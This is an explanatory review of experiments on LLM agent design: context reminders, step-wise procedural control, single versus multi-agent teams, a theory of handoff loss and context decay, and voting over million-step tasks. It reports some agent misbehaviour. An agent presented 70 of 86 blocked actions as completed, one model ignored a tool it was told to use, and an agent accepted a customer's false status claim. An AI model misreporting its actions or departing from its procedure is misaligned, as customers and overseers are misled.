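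Before the model responds to a tool result, OpenDev checks for eight situations, such as the agent declaring a task finished while items on its to-do list are still open. In that case, it adds a short message naming those items to the end of the conversation. OpenDev presents the reminder as a user message because agents in early experiments complied noticeably more often with user messages than with reminders marked as system instructions.

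The program shows a reminder about open items at most twice and one about a failed tool at most three times. Before Bui added these limits, some reminders appeared after every step and the agent got stuck responding to them. The detectors are ordinary code and take almost no compute to run. Bui says the reminders fixed each failure they targeted, but does not compare success rates with and without them.

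Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, tested a system of reminders that takes extra computation because a second model monitors the agent. The second model keeps notes on requirements, facts about the environment and failed attempts, and decides at every step whether to remind the agent of something. In one airline conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, although the records showed an ordinary membership. Without reminders, the agent accepted the claim and paid compensation. When reminders were used, the second model told the agent to rely on the verified record.

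Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 55.0 to 61.8 percent on τ²-bench and from 37.6 to 45.9 percent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the reminders. When Opus 4.6 also did the tasks, the gains were only 2.5 and 2.4 points. On Terminal-Bench's 85 tasks, Sonnet's gain amounts to seven more successes and Opus's to two. Part of Sonnet's gain may come from having a stronger model write its reminders.

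Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the system on τ²-bench, again with Sonnet 4.5 as the agent.

| Version | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No reminders | 55.0 |
| Reminders when the second model judges them useful | 61.2 |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5 |
| All notes shown at every step | 58.6 |
| Reminders without stored notes | 60.8 |
| Mem0, a general system that stores and retrieves notes | 60.8 |

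Wu and colleagues conclude that selective reminders work best. Their system has the highest average when the three domains count equally, but a reminder at every step did just as well over all tasks. They ran each task once per version, and the full system's retail score is 58.8 percent in the main results and 57.0 percent in this comparison, so differences of a point or two mean little. The evidence is clearer that several kinds of reminder beat none. Showing the agent every note helped less, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that an accurate checklist often isn't enough.

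For the refund shop, a simple version would be a line of code that repeats the rule on card numbers just before the agent writes to the customer. This keeps the full procedure available and needs no second model. The agent could still ignore the rule, so a payment limit would still need code that blocks payments over the limit.

### When a case doesn't fit the procedure

An agent that sees only its current step may mishandle a case that its instructions don't anticipate. Suppose the cracked kettle was a gift and the recipient asks for the refund. The Identify step requires the person asking to be the buyer. An agent with all twenty rules might notice that the Decide step has an exception for broken goods and ask how the shop wants to treat gifts. An agent that sees only the Identify step is more likely to reject the request.

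Schabert and Peters found a case of this kind by accident. In a warehouse procedure that they later excluded, a faulty tool gave the wrong answer about barcodes in 62 of 150 test cases. When DeepSeek had the whole procedure, it often ignored the tool, read the answer from the input data and was right 57 percent of the time. When it received one step at a time, it used the tool's answer as instructed and was right only 45 percent of the time. The researchers regard the higher score as a failure to follow the procedure. Ignoring the tool might help a warehouse if the tool was broken, but not if the tool was there to catch false data.

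Controlling an agent from an outside program adds errors when the program misidentifies the step. Zhang and colleagues' program used a model to identify which step the user meant. When another model reworded the users' requests, the program's model still identified the right step almost 98 percent of the time. But success fell from 92 to 58 percent with directives and from 100 to 78 percent with enforcement, because one wrong directive is enough to spoil an episode. The rewording did not affect agents that had only the transcript or the checklist.

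The program's plan can also be wrong. About half of the steps that Qwen3-235B wrongly left undone under enforcement were ones the program had mistakenly marked as blocked. On PM-Bench, where an agent must recognise from ordinary text when a promised action is due, enforcing the program's decisions lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score from 0.63 to 0.55. The program rejected about 22 actions per run, including 17 that were correct. Kang and colleagues' verifier made similar mistakes. Of 18 failed runs they examined, 10 failed because the verifier sent the customer to a human too early.

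The customer may not be able to tell that an action was refused. The program refused 86 actions by Qwen3.6-35B, and the agent's replies presented 70 of them as completed. In the refund case, the lock would stop the payment while the agent told the customer that the money was on its way. When the program told the agent about the refusal immediately, so that it could correct its reply, none of 89 refusals led to a false report.

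Zhang and colleagues recommend that the program show which step it has matched to a request, and ask when no step fits. They also found that an automatic check could flag every episode in which the program had wrongly blocked a step, so the program could fall back to directives in those episodes. Schabert and Peters propose letting the server choose the next step from tool results, as Balaji and colleagues' state machine already does. That restores the branches that someone has written down, but the owner of the gift kettle still needs a way to reach a person who can make an exception.

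## Do several agents with separate contexts beat one agent?

A shop that replaces its refund agent with four agents gives each of them a fresh context as well as a shorter prompt. To test whether the separate contexts help, an experimenter needs to compare the four agents with a single agent that does the same work with the same model, tools and instructions.

*RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a main agent and subagents that have separate contexts, using a robot arm. The main agent chooses a subgoal, such as picking up a cup, and hands it to a subagent. The subagent studies the camera images, chooses where to grip, and corrects the gripper's position, often over several attempts. It then reports the outcome, the reason for it and any unresolved problem, but the details of its attempts stay in its own context. In the single-agent version, the agent does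 all of this in one continuous conversation. The instructions for each role enter the conversation when the agent first needs them and stay there.

Both versions used Gemini 3.8 Flash on 40 simulated tabletop tasks, with three episodes per task.

| | With subagents | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 54 of 120 | 49 of 120 |
| Model calls per episode | 41.6 | 41.1 |
| Average input per call | 13,070 tokens | 55,010 tokens |
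| Total tokens per episode | 597,000 | 2,909,000 |
| Cost per episode | $0.51 | $1.22 |

The subagents' lead of 4 percentage points is weak evidence that several agents beat one. If the two designs were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up in about half of all such experiments. The results fit anything from an 8-point loss to a 17-point gain. Lee and colleagues report no significance test. A paired comparison of the same tasks might narrow that range.

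The saving in tokens is much clearer. Both versions made about the same number of calls, so nearly all of the saving comes from shorter inputs. Because the harness resends the conversation with every call, the amount the model reads grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. An agent that makes 40 calls, each adding 2,000 tokens, reads about 1.6 million tokens in total. Four agents that make ten calls each together read about 440,000, plus their handoff notes and any instructions they all need. In the robot experiment, the token count rose by a factor of 4.9 but the bill rose by only 2.4, probably because of prompt caching.

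The subagents had both a shorter history and fewer instructions in context than the single agent, which accumulated the prompts of every role it had played. So even a large difference in success would not have shown which of the two mattered.

### The case for one context

Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that a team of agents starts with a disadvantage. They rely on the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data can't add information about what the data describe.

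Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context that a single agent would have, and M the message that one agent in a team writes from C for the next. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Because M comes from C alone,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The same holds for errors. Suppose the Decide agent reads only a note from the Identify agent and reaches the right verdict in 90 percent of cases. An agent with the whole transcript could write the same note, ignore everything else and reach the same verdict, so it can do at least as well. It may do better, since the transcript might mention a cracked kettle that the note leaves out.

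This proof compares the best possible use of each text. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, so Tran and Kiela replace C with a degraded version, the part of the context that the model manages to use. The full context still contains at least as much information as the message, but the theorem doesn't show that the degraded context does. An agent with a good message can therefore beat one that uses a long context badly.

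The inequality also has no term for computation, so a developer can't use it to work out whether 1,000 tokens of reasoning are more useful in one agent or split among five. Tran and Kiela had to find that out by experiment.

### Equal budgets for thinking

They tested four models, without tools, on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. Each design had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates to reason before it answers. The single agent could use all of them in one call. In the sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps, one agent worked on each step with an equal share of the tokens, and an aggregator wrote the answer. Another team had two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic working in parallel. In the debate design, two agents answered the question and then criticised each other's answers.

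The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all models and both sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

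The teams beat the single agent only when the limit is 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for any useful reasoning. With high limits, debate and parallel roles nearly match the single agent's accuracy but use more tokens. Agents didn't have to use all the tokens they were allowed. On the harder set of questions, with a limit of 10,000 tokens, a single agent based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B used 724 tokens on average and answered 41.7 percent correctly. The debating agents used 2,506 and answered 36.0 percent correctly.

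Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. On the harder questions with 5,000 tokens allowed, debate scored 47.0 percent and the plain single agent 41.9 percent. The single agent scored 45.5 percent when the researchers asked it to compare several interpretations of the question before answering, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The budgets for the Gemini models may also have been unequal, because Google's setting guides the amount of thinking without strictly limiting it. With 1,000 tokens requested, the sequential team's visible reasoning came to about 690 tokens and the single agent's to about 390.

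With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the sequential team correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, while the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes uncovered an answer the single agent had missed, but it also strayed further from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

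All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In a further test without a token limit, the newest model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.1 percent as a single agent and 48.9 percent as a sequential team, so the extra agents made almost no difference on this kind of question.

### Damaged reasoning

Tran and Kiela then tested their prediction that a team of agents becomes competitive when a single agent can't use its context well. They ran Qwen3-30B with 1,000 thinking tokens, damaged its reasoning text, and let it continue from the damaged text to an answer.

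| Damage to the reasoning | One agent (% correct) | Sequential team (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% replaced | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% replaced | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 70% masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 70% deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The team overtook the single agent when random words replaced most of the reasoning, and perhaps when mask symbols did. This supports the prediction in principle, but replacing words is a poor model of a long refund case. It damaged only the model's own writing, not the question, and few agents have a history in which seven words in ten are random. Adding irrelevant sentences comes closest to a long run, and the single agent stayed ahead in that test.

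The experiment also does not test narrow instructions, because each step agent was told to perform only its own step but still saw the original question and the complete plan. It received the earlier agents' results but not their private reasoning. The sequential team therefore combines a shorter history, separate agents and a fixed order of steps.

### One agent in every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) compares a team of agents with a single agent that carries out the team's whole plan. In both conditions, a program runs the same steps in the same order. In the team, each call starts a new context with the prompt for its role and whatever the workflow passes on. In the single-agent version, the program adds each role's prompt to one growing conversation.

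The paper includes a short proof that helps separate the four changes. Suppose that all agents in a team use the same model, and that a single agent receives the same prompt and history at every step as the team member would have. If the tools are deterministic and the random choices in generating text are the same, the single agent and the team produce identical transcripts, because the model receives the same input at each step. Making the Reply step a "separate agent" therefore changes nothing unless the new agent has different input, a different model or different tools.

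In practice, the team members read different things, because they didn't see everything that had gone before. This made little difference to the results. The researchers tested two automatic methods of designing workflows, AFlow and their own OneFlow, with GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks of programming, mathematics and reading. Merging AFlow's agents into one raised one score by a point, left one unchanged and lowered four by 0.7 to 3.7 points. Merging OneFlow's agents changed no score by more than 0.7 points. OneFlow was designed with a single agent in mind, and it favours fewer agents with longer, more comprehensive prompts.

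The paper also reports large estimated savings. Merging AFlow's workflow into one agent cut the cost of one set of reading questions from $1.44 to $0.53. These estimates assume that the provider charges only once for text that stays in the conversation. The researchers ran Qwen-3 8B themselves, so they could measure the effect of reusing earlier processing. The merged AFlow agent processed 42 percent more input per programming problem than the team but took about as long, 54 seconds against 55. It solved 90.5 percent of the problems and the team solved 86.8 percent, a difference of about six problems out of 164. The merged OneFlow agent was slightly slower than its team.

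So a single agent cost less than several here but more in the robot experiment. The Qwen workflows used a few thousand input tokens per problem, whereas the robot agent read 55,000 in an average call. When a task takes only a few short steps, four agents may each have to read the same task description, and there is little history for them to avoid reading. In a long run with many failed attempts, history makes up most of what a single agent reads.

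### When a team wins by a wide margin

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) reports a much larger gain for a team, on a task that requires planning, tracking state and finding facts in a long context. The baseline was self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer counts. GPT-5 scored 57.0 percent with self-consistency and 96.5 percent, at a similar cost, as a team that an expert had designed for the task. The open model GPT-OSS rose from 26.1 to 36.1 percent. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the expert's design because it kept making calculation and retrieval mistakes regardless of the arrangement.

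Software that designs teams automatically did much worse on the same task. It produced only three statistically significant gains, of 4.3 to 6.6 points, at 1.9 to 5 times the cost of the baseline. *PACE* (2026), an audit that pools nine studies, found a similar pattern. Three such frameworks beat a single pass of step-by-step reasoning in only 28 to 33 percent of comparisons. Two others did better, DyLAN at 44 percent and MAS-Orchestra at 50 percent. The nine studies include Tran and Kiela's, so the audit partly repeats evidence already described.

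GPT-5's large improvement shows that a well-chosen division of work can matter a great deal. The comparison with self-consistency can't show how much of the improvement comes from separate contexts, because the expert also contributed knowledge of how to solve the problem. Measuring the effect of separate contexts would require a single agent to follow the expert's steps in one conversation, as the merged agents in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* followed AFlow's steps.

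Researchers seem to disagree about which models benefit most. Kim and colleagues compared five ways of coordinating agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). According to Tran and Kiela's summary of the results, the benefits at equal computation occur mainly in weaker models and harder settings, and they shrink or reverse as models improve. On the expert's task, however, the strongest model gained most and GPT-4o gained hardly anything.

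Both patterns make sense if splitting helps an agent that fails at the whole task but can do the parts. GPT-4o couldn't do the parts, while GPT-5 could and had 43 points left to gain. A model that already gets nearly everything right alone has little to gain from a team, and the messages still add overhead. In the refund case, splitting would then most help a shop whose agent does each step well in isolation but fails when it has to do them all.

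### Better at instructions, worse at mathematics

Fu and colleagues found no gain that large when they tested six multi-agent workflows on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1. EvoAgent, which revises its agents' prompts, scored 79.7 percent over all tasks, compared with 76.7 percent for the single agent. It used 1.27 times as many tokens as the single agent. The other five workflows scored between 1.7 and 8.8 points below the single agent.

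One of the ten benchmarks, IFEval, measures how well a model follows instructions, and the six teams spread out widely on it.

| Workflow | IFEval score (%) | All ten benchmarks (%) | Tokens per task, single agent = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 63.1 | 76.7 | 1 |
| ChatEval | 85.3 | 74.9 | 4.34 |
| AutoGen | 67.6 | 67.9 | 0.49 |
| EvoAgent | 65.6 | 79.7 | 1.27 |
| CAMEL | 60.4 | 68.6 | 0.33 |
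| LLM-Debate | 53.2 | 74.7 | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 43.0 | 69.3 | 0.36 |

ChatEval's 22-point gain on IFEval, which appeared in all three runs, is the best evidence in this group that a team can follow instructions better than one agent. However, ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens over the whole suite, and it may have gained by producing and comparing more drafts. Jarvis, which plans a task and assigns the parts to executors, is closer to the idea of narrow subtasks, but it lost 20 points.

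More discussion also reduced accuracy. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, ChatEval solved 4 percent of the problems and the single agent solved 49 percent. In one run on school mathematics, Fu and colleagues compared the first answer of ChatEval's "Math Expert" with the team's final answer on 371 problems. The team turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6.

The ranking also depends on the task. On GAIA, whose questions require searching and reading files, Jarvis solved 47 percent of tasks against the single agent's 38 percent and used 28 percent fewer tokens. EvoAgent lost its lead, solving 36 percent. Each system attempted GAIA only once, so these differences are less certain than the others. Still, Jarvis did worst on instruction tasks and best on search tasks, which is a reason not to choose a workflow by its average score.

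### Isolated workers and shared documents

*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence against the idea that teams do well when their members work in isolation, as they should if separation itself were useful. The evidence comes from 28,568 workflows that an automatic search produced for 26 kinds of logic puzzle, with GPT-5.4 mini and nano as agents, without tools. The researchers looked for features associated with higher scores, then checked those associations on searches they had held back.

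On the typical puzzle, workflows that began with isolated workers and had a final agent combine their answers scored 4.5 points lower than others. According to Cadet's team, Kim and colleagues had earlier found that uncoordinated agents can amplify errors. Workflows in which workers took turns reading and adding to a shared document scored 13.5 points higher than those without one. These workflows cost about twice as much as debates or isolated workers, so some of the advantage may come from the additional reading.

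Workflows whose prompts were longer than the median for their puzzle also scored 11.8 points higher, and longer prompts went with higher scores in all 13 kinds of puzzle in this check. Cadet and colleagues don't claim that length caused the higher scores. The search improved prompts and workflows together, so the longer prompts may often have belonged to designs that were better in other ways.

The finding is a reason to be careful about what to cut when narrowing an agent's instructions. A prompt can be long without containing many rules, so a prompt for one role can be both narrow and detailed. The successful prompts also had more slots, which the program filled with the puzzle and other agents' results. A shop that shortens its Pay prompt to "issue the refund" removes the rules for other steps, but it may also remove the explanation of the Pay step's own rules.

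This study's comparison with single agents is weaker. On one navigation puzzle, GPT-5.4 scored 10 percent and the average workflow of smaller models scored 89 percent. But GPT-5.4 had one attempt with one call, while a workflow could make up to twenty calls, and this puzzle was among those with the largest gains.

### What varied in each comparison

The cleanest comparisons differ in what they held fixed.

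| Comparison | Fewer instructions in view | Shorter history | Separate agents | Different control of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | hardly, since a model chose the subgoals in both |
| Tran and Kiela, sequential team | hardly, since every agent saw the question and plan | yes | yes | yes, the team followed a fixed plan |
| *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* | yes, earlier role prompts stayed in the merged conversation | yes | yes | no |

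*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* and Fu and colleagues compare complete designs that combine several of these changes. Cadet and colleagues mostly compare teams with other teams, and all the agents in those teams see the original task.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of narrower instructions. An experiment that did would test the same team with the same handoffs under two conditions, first giving each agent only its own rules and then giving every agent the rules for all roles. In the refund case, the four agents would pass along the same notes in both conditions, but in the second the Reply agent would also see the fraud check and the thirty-day limit. If its e-mails were equally good in both, its narrow prompt would have contributed nothing, and any advantage over a single agent would have to come from the shorter history or the fixed order.

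### Skills instead of subagents

Practice has moved towards fewer agents in one common setting. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advised companies to consider merging subagents back into the main agent, which then has one system prompt and loads skills, the instruction files described earlier, as needed. In comparisons across "several enterprise deployments", this design frequently did better work than either subagents or a single prompt containing everything, often at lower cost and with less delay.

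One company put about a dozen specialist subagents behind its customer-facing agent and found that they slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. Anthropic also sees many companies give each department its own subagent, so the system resembles the organisation chart. A typical proposal has a request classifier, a fixed series of reasoning steps and an orchestrator on top. Such proposals often get the feedback that the model no longer needs most of this structure, and that one clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm output checks would cover most cases.

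The comparison between skills and the all-in-one prompt matters most for the claim about narrow instructions. Both designs use one agent with one history, and the agent chooses the order of steps. The main difference is how many instructions, and sometimes tools, are in its context at a time. If skills do better, narrower instructions help even without separate agents. That would agree with the experiments in which models followed each rule less often as rules accumulated.

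The evidence is weak, though. Anthropic describes the deployments only in outline, and "frequently" allows for cases with the opposite result. A company that rewrites a large prompt as a set of skills probably also removes old and contradictory rules, which may help on its own.

Anthropic still recommends subagents in three situations: when a single agent's performance measurably declines as its context fills up, when several tasks can run in parallel and their contexts can be discarded afterward, and when an agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions in its system prompt. The third situation supports narrower instructions, while the first two mainly concern accumulated context and speed.

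Anthropic still uses its own research system, described in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), as an example of subagents that work. The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because several agents can search for different facts at the same time, and the orchestrator needs only their findings, not every page they read. Tran and Kiela cite the 2025 account for the view that much of the apparent advantage of multiple agents comes from using more computation. That extra computation is less useful to a customer waiting for a reply than to a researcher who wants a thorough search.

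The refund shop's work resembles the customer-service deployments more than the research system. Decide can't start until Identify has found the order, so four agents would save no time by working in parallel, and most cases are too short for separate contexts to save many tokens. The shop might still want a separate Pay agent to keep permissions apart, which is another benefit Anthropic sees in subagents. If only the Pay agent has the tool that moves money, a customer who persuades the Reply agent to promise a refund can't make that agent send one.

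## How long must a task be before splitting it pays?

Four refund agents have shorter histories than one, but they pass the case on three times, and each handoff can lose information. Anchan and Sen, whose pilot with padded contexts showed a language model dropping its answer line, also developed a theory of this tradeoff. It weighs the losses at handoffs against the way a single agent fails more often per step as its history grows. Their formulas give the task length at which the team starts to do better.

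### Adding up the risk of failure

In the theory, a task is a chain of L steps, each a single call to a language model. The task succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the steps fail independently.

The success rates of the steps multiply, which makes two designs awkward to compare. Anchan and Sen therefore use log-loss, which adds across steps. A step's log-loss is −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the chance that the step fails. When ε is small, the log-loss is almost equal to it. For example, a step that fails 2 percent of the time has a log-loss of 0.0202. If the log-losses of a task's steps add up to G, the task succeeds with probability e^(−G).

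Anchan and Sen illustrate the remaining symbols with an agent that reconciles one ledger transaction per step. They chose the values to be plausible and did not measure them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| c₀ | tokens in the task statement | 1,000 |
| k | tokens that each step adds to the context | 400 |
| s | tokens in a handoff note | 300 |
| λ | rise in a step's log-loss for each token in the context | 0.000005 |
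| h | log-loss that each handoff adds | 0.02 |
| m | steps per agent | 1, to begin with |

A step with an almost empty context has a log-loss of 0.002. An agent working alone then fails at the 22nd transaction 5 percent of the time and at the hundredth 19 percent of the time. A fresh agent that reads only the task statement, a note and one transaction fails about 1 percent of the time.

The handoff penalty h covers only what the note fails to pass on. A note also shortens the context, which helps the next agent, but that benefit enters the formulas separately, through λ.

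### The crossover

Suppose each step goes to a fresh agent. At step t, an agent working alone on the whole task has c₀ + kt tokens in its context, and a fresh agent has c₀ + s + k. The lone agent therefore has k(t − 1) − s more tokens, which add λ(k(t − 1) − s) to its log-loss. Using a fresh agent instead adds h to the log-loss at every step except the first, which needs no note.

Adding up steps 2 to L gives the team's total advantage:

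(L − 1) × (λkL/2 − λs − h)

This is positive when

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

In the illustration, the right-hand side is 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002, or 21.5, so one-step agents do better overall on tasks of 22 steps or more. A fresh agent does better on an individual step from step 12 on, but by then the team has made ten handoffs that did more harm than good, and it needs ten more steps to make up the loss.

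At 22 steps, both designs complete about 52 percent of tasks, so the choice hardly matters near this crossover. Raising the handoff penalty from 0.02 to 0.05 moves the crossover to 52 steps. With the penalty still at 0.02, a better language model that halves λ moves it to 42 steps, so a split that helped with an older model may no longer help with a newer one.

### How many steps should each agent take?

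Handing off after every step wastes handoffs. An agent that does m steps carries, on average, about km/2 tokens of its own work, which costs λkm/2 per step. Its handoff costs h but serves m steps, so it costs h/m per step. The sum of the two is smallest where its derivative, λk/2 − h/m², equals zero, which gives

m = √(2h/(λk))

With the values above, m is the square root of 20, or about 4.5 steps per agent. Cheap handoffs and fast decay favour short assignments, and costly handoffs and slow decay favour long ones. Applying the theory to a task of 100 steps shows how much this matters:

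| Steps per agent | Handoffs | Chance of completing 100 steps (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 49 | 12% |
| 5 | 19 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 | 12% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |

A developer who misses the best value by a factor of two loses little. The assignment size also changes how long a task must be before splitting it is worthwhile. With five steps per agent, the minimum is 8 steps instead of 22.

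The refund shop's procedure has four steps, but the theory measures a task's length in calls to the language model. Under the illustration's values, if a simple case takes four calls, splitting it among four agents with one call each lowers the success rate from 95 percent with a single agent to 90 percent. If a difficult case takes twenty calls, splitting it among four agents with five calls each raises the success rate from 57 percent to 71 percent.

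The length of the note involves a similar trade-off, because a longer note passes on more, which lowers h, but gives the next agent more to read. For one-step agents, the best length is where one more token lowers h by exactly λ. Here another 100 tokens add a penalty of only 0.0005 per step, so they are worth including if they lower h by at least a fortieth. The shop should probably err towards longer notes.

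### When splitting never pays

If failures don't become more common as the context grows, λ is zero. Every step then carries the same risk of failure whoever does it, and a team adds h for each handoff. A single agent therefore always does at least as well as a team, however long the task is and however the work is divided. Anchan and Sen thus reach Tran and Kiela's conclusion without the data processing argument. They attribute the disagreement between sceptics and supporters of teams to this one assumption about whether reliability decays as the context grows.

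In practice, the failure rate may not rise in a straight line with context size. If it stays flat up to some size and rises only after that, handoffs before that point gain nothing. It can also rise and then level off. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, a fresh one-step agent gains at most 0.163 per step but each handoff loses 0.204, so splitting into one-step agents never helps. With five-step agents, each handoff still loses 0.204, but the gains add up over five steps, and splitting first helps when the task reaches nine steps. A coarser split may therefore help even when the finest possible one doesn't.

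The theory covers only one of the four changes that usually come with splitting, the shorter history. It counts a single agent that clears its conversation and continues from its own note as a split system, and it includes the number of rules in the prompt only as part of the length of the task statement. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) proves that splitting also lowers the total cost of carrying context, as it did in the robot experiment, if the developer knows in advance how the whole task will go and divides it correctly. The proof leaves out context compression, which would give a single agent some of the same saving.

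### A test on ledgers

Anchan and Sen then ran the task from their illustration with gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort. The agent starts with a balance of 50,000 and updates it through deposits, withdrawals, fees, holds, releases and reversals. A release or reversal refers to an earlier transaction only by its number, so the agent has to look back three to twelve transactions to find the amount. Administrative text pads each transaction to about 400 tokens.

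In the split system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note that had to include the balance, every open hold, and the number and amount of each of the last twelve transactions. Both systems worked through the same 100 ledgers at each length.

To predict the results, the researchers measured the theory's two quantities, decay and the loss from a handoff. They measured decay on the single agent's own steps, where the failure rate rose from 2.7 percent below 2,000 tokens to 71 percent above 36,000. They estimated the handoff loss on 100 other ledgers. An agent processed twelve transactions, and then the next five were run twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. The agents with a note made fewer mistakes, 2.0 percent against 5.2 percent, because their contexts were shorter. After the researchers adjusted for context length, the loss appeared to be 0.036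 per handoff.

The predictions concern ledgers in which every non-fee step was correct and every note carried the balance forward unchanged. Anchan and Sen left out fees because each fee is a percentage of the balance, so a single early mistake makes all later fees wrong.

| Transactions | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, split | Non-fee steps right, one agent (predicted → observed) | Non-fee steps right, split (predicted → observed) |
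|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 46% → 50% | 61% → 69% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 1% → 6% | 27% → 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 0% → 0% | 7% → 11% |

The split system scored higher than the single agent at every length on both measures, and no prediction was off by more than 9 points. Its lead in final balances was barely significant at 20 transactions (p = 0.049) but clearer at 50 and 100. The single agent did slightly better than predicted, which would happen if its failures were concentrated in a few hard ledgers rather than occurring independently.

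The theory predicted that the split system would start to outperform a single agent at 10 transactions, but the shortest ledgers tested had 20. The experiment therefore confirms that the split system does better on long ledgers but doesn't show that a single agent does better on short ones. Resampling the data gave a range of 6 to 27 transactions for the crossover, so the measurements alone didn't establish that the split system would do better even at 20.

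The handoff loss is the least certain input. Its interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with notes that lose nothing and with notes that lose five times the estimate. Anchan and Sen chose their analysis, including the decision to leave out fees, after all the runs were complete. That makes the close match between prediction and outcome less impressive, though it doesn't affect the final balances.

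Both systems could generate up to 512 tokens per step, not counting the notes. At 20 transactions, the split system generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent. At 100, they generated about the same number because the single agent's reasoning grew longer as its context filled up. The single agent hit the 512-token limit in 5.1 percent of its calls, compared with 0.13 percent for the split system, and those calls counted as failures. On ledgers where neither system hit the limit, the split system still led by 65 to 49 percent at 20 transactions and by 16 to 2 percent at 50. Only 12 such ledgers remained at 100 transactions, too few for a reliable comparison. At 100 transactions, the single agent also read 2.0 million tokens per ledger, compared with 0.2 million for the split system.

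Even the better design got nine in ten of the longest ledgers wrong, so a firm that needed correct balances would give either agent a calculator. With larger models or higher reasoning effort, accuracy would probably fall more slowly as ledgers got longer, and splitting would start to help only on longer ledgers, but Anchan and Sen tested neither change.

Every agent had the same rules and only the history changed, so the result doesn't show whether narrower instructions help. The experiment also doesn't separate the ways a long history does harm. For example, the decay curve includes any tendency to repeat earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues found in running-total tasks.

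The note suited the task unusually well because no release or reversal reached back more than twelve transactions, and the note listed the last twelve and every open hold. If a customer could reverse a payment from thirty transactions ago, the single agent would still have the amount in its context, but the split system would have lost it.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task as finely as possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models working alone rarely get past five or six disks.

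Each agent made a single move. Its prompt contained the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk, and the agent returned its move and the new position. The agents used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap language model. A program discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were wrong much more often. It kept sampling answers for each step until one was three votes ahead of every other. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

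Let p be the chance that one answer is right and v the lead that an answer needs to win. In the worst case, where all wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a system without voting has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of votes per step stays manageable.

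Meyerson and colleagues argue for one step per agent because agents vote on whole answers, which have to match, and the cost of getting matching answers rises exponentially with the number of steps in each. But by their formula, at one error per thousand steps, giving each agent five steps would cost less than 1 percent more than giving it one. Giving each agent ten thousand steps would cost about 22,000 times as much as giving it one.

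Handoffs matter as much as votes. Anchan and Sen point out that the chance of success can't exceed e^(−(L − 1)h), however well the agents vote. With a million steps, even a one-in-a-million risk at each handoff limits success to about 35 percent, and the 0.02 in their illustration would make success practically impossible. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this problem because the best next move depends only on the current positions of the 20 disks, which fit in a few lines. When handoffs carry no risk, the square-root formula also gives a single step as the best assignment length.

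The million steps show what a fresh context can do when voting corrects the remaining errors, a program controls the order of steps, and someone has supplied a correct strategy and a division into steps. They don't show that fewer rules help, because every agent received the same strategy, as with the ledgers. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested execution, not insight, and that finding such a division for other tasks remains an open problem. They also acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the puzzle.

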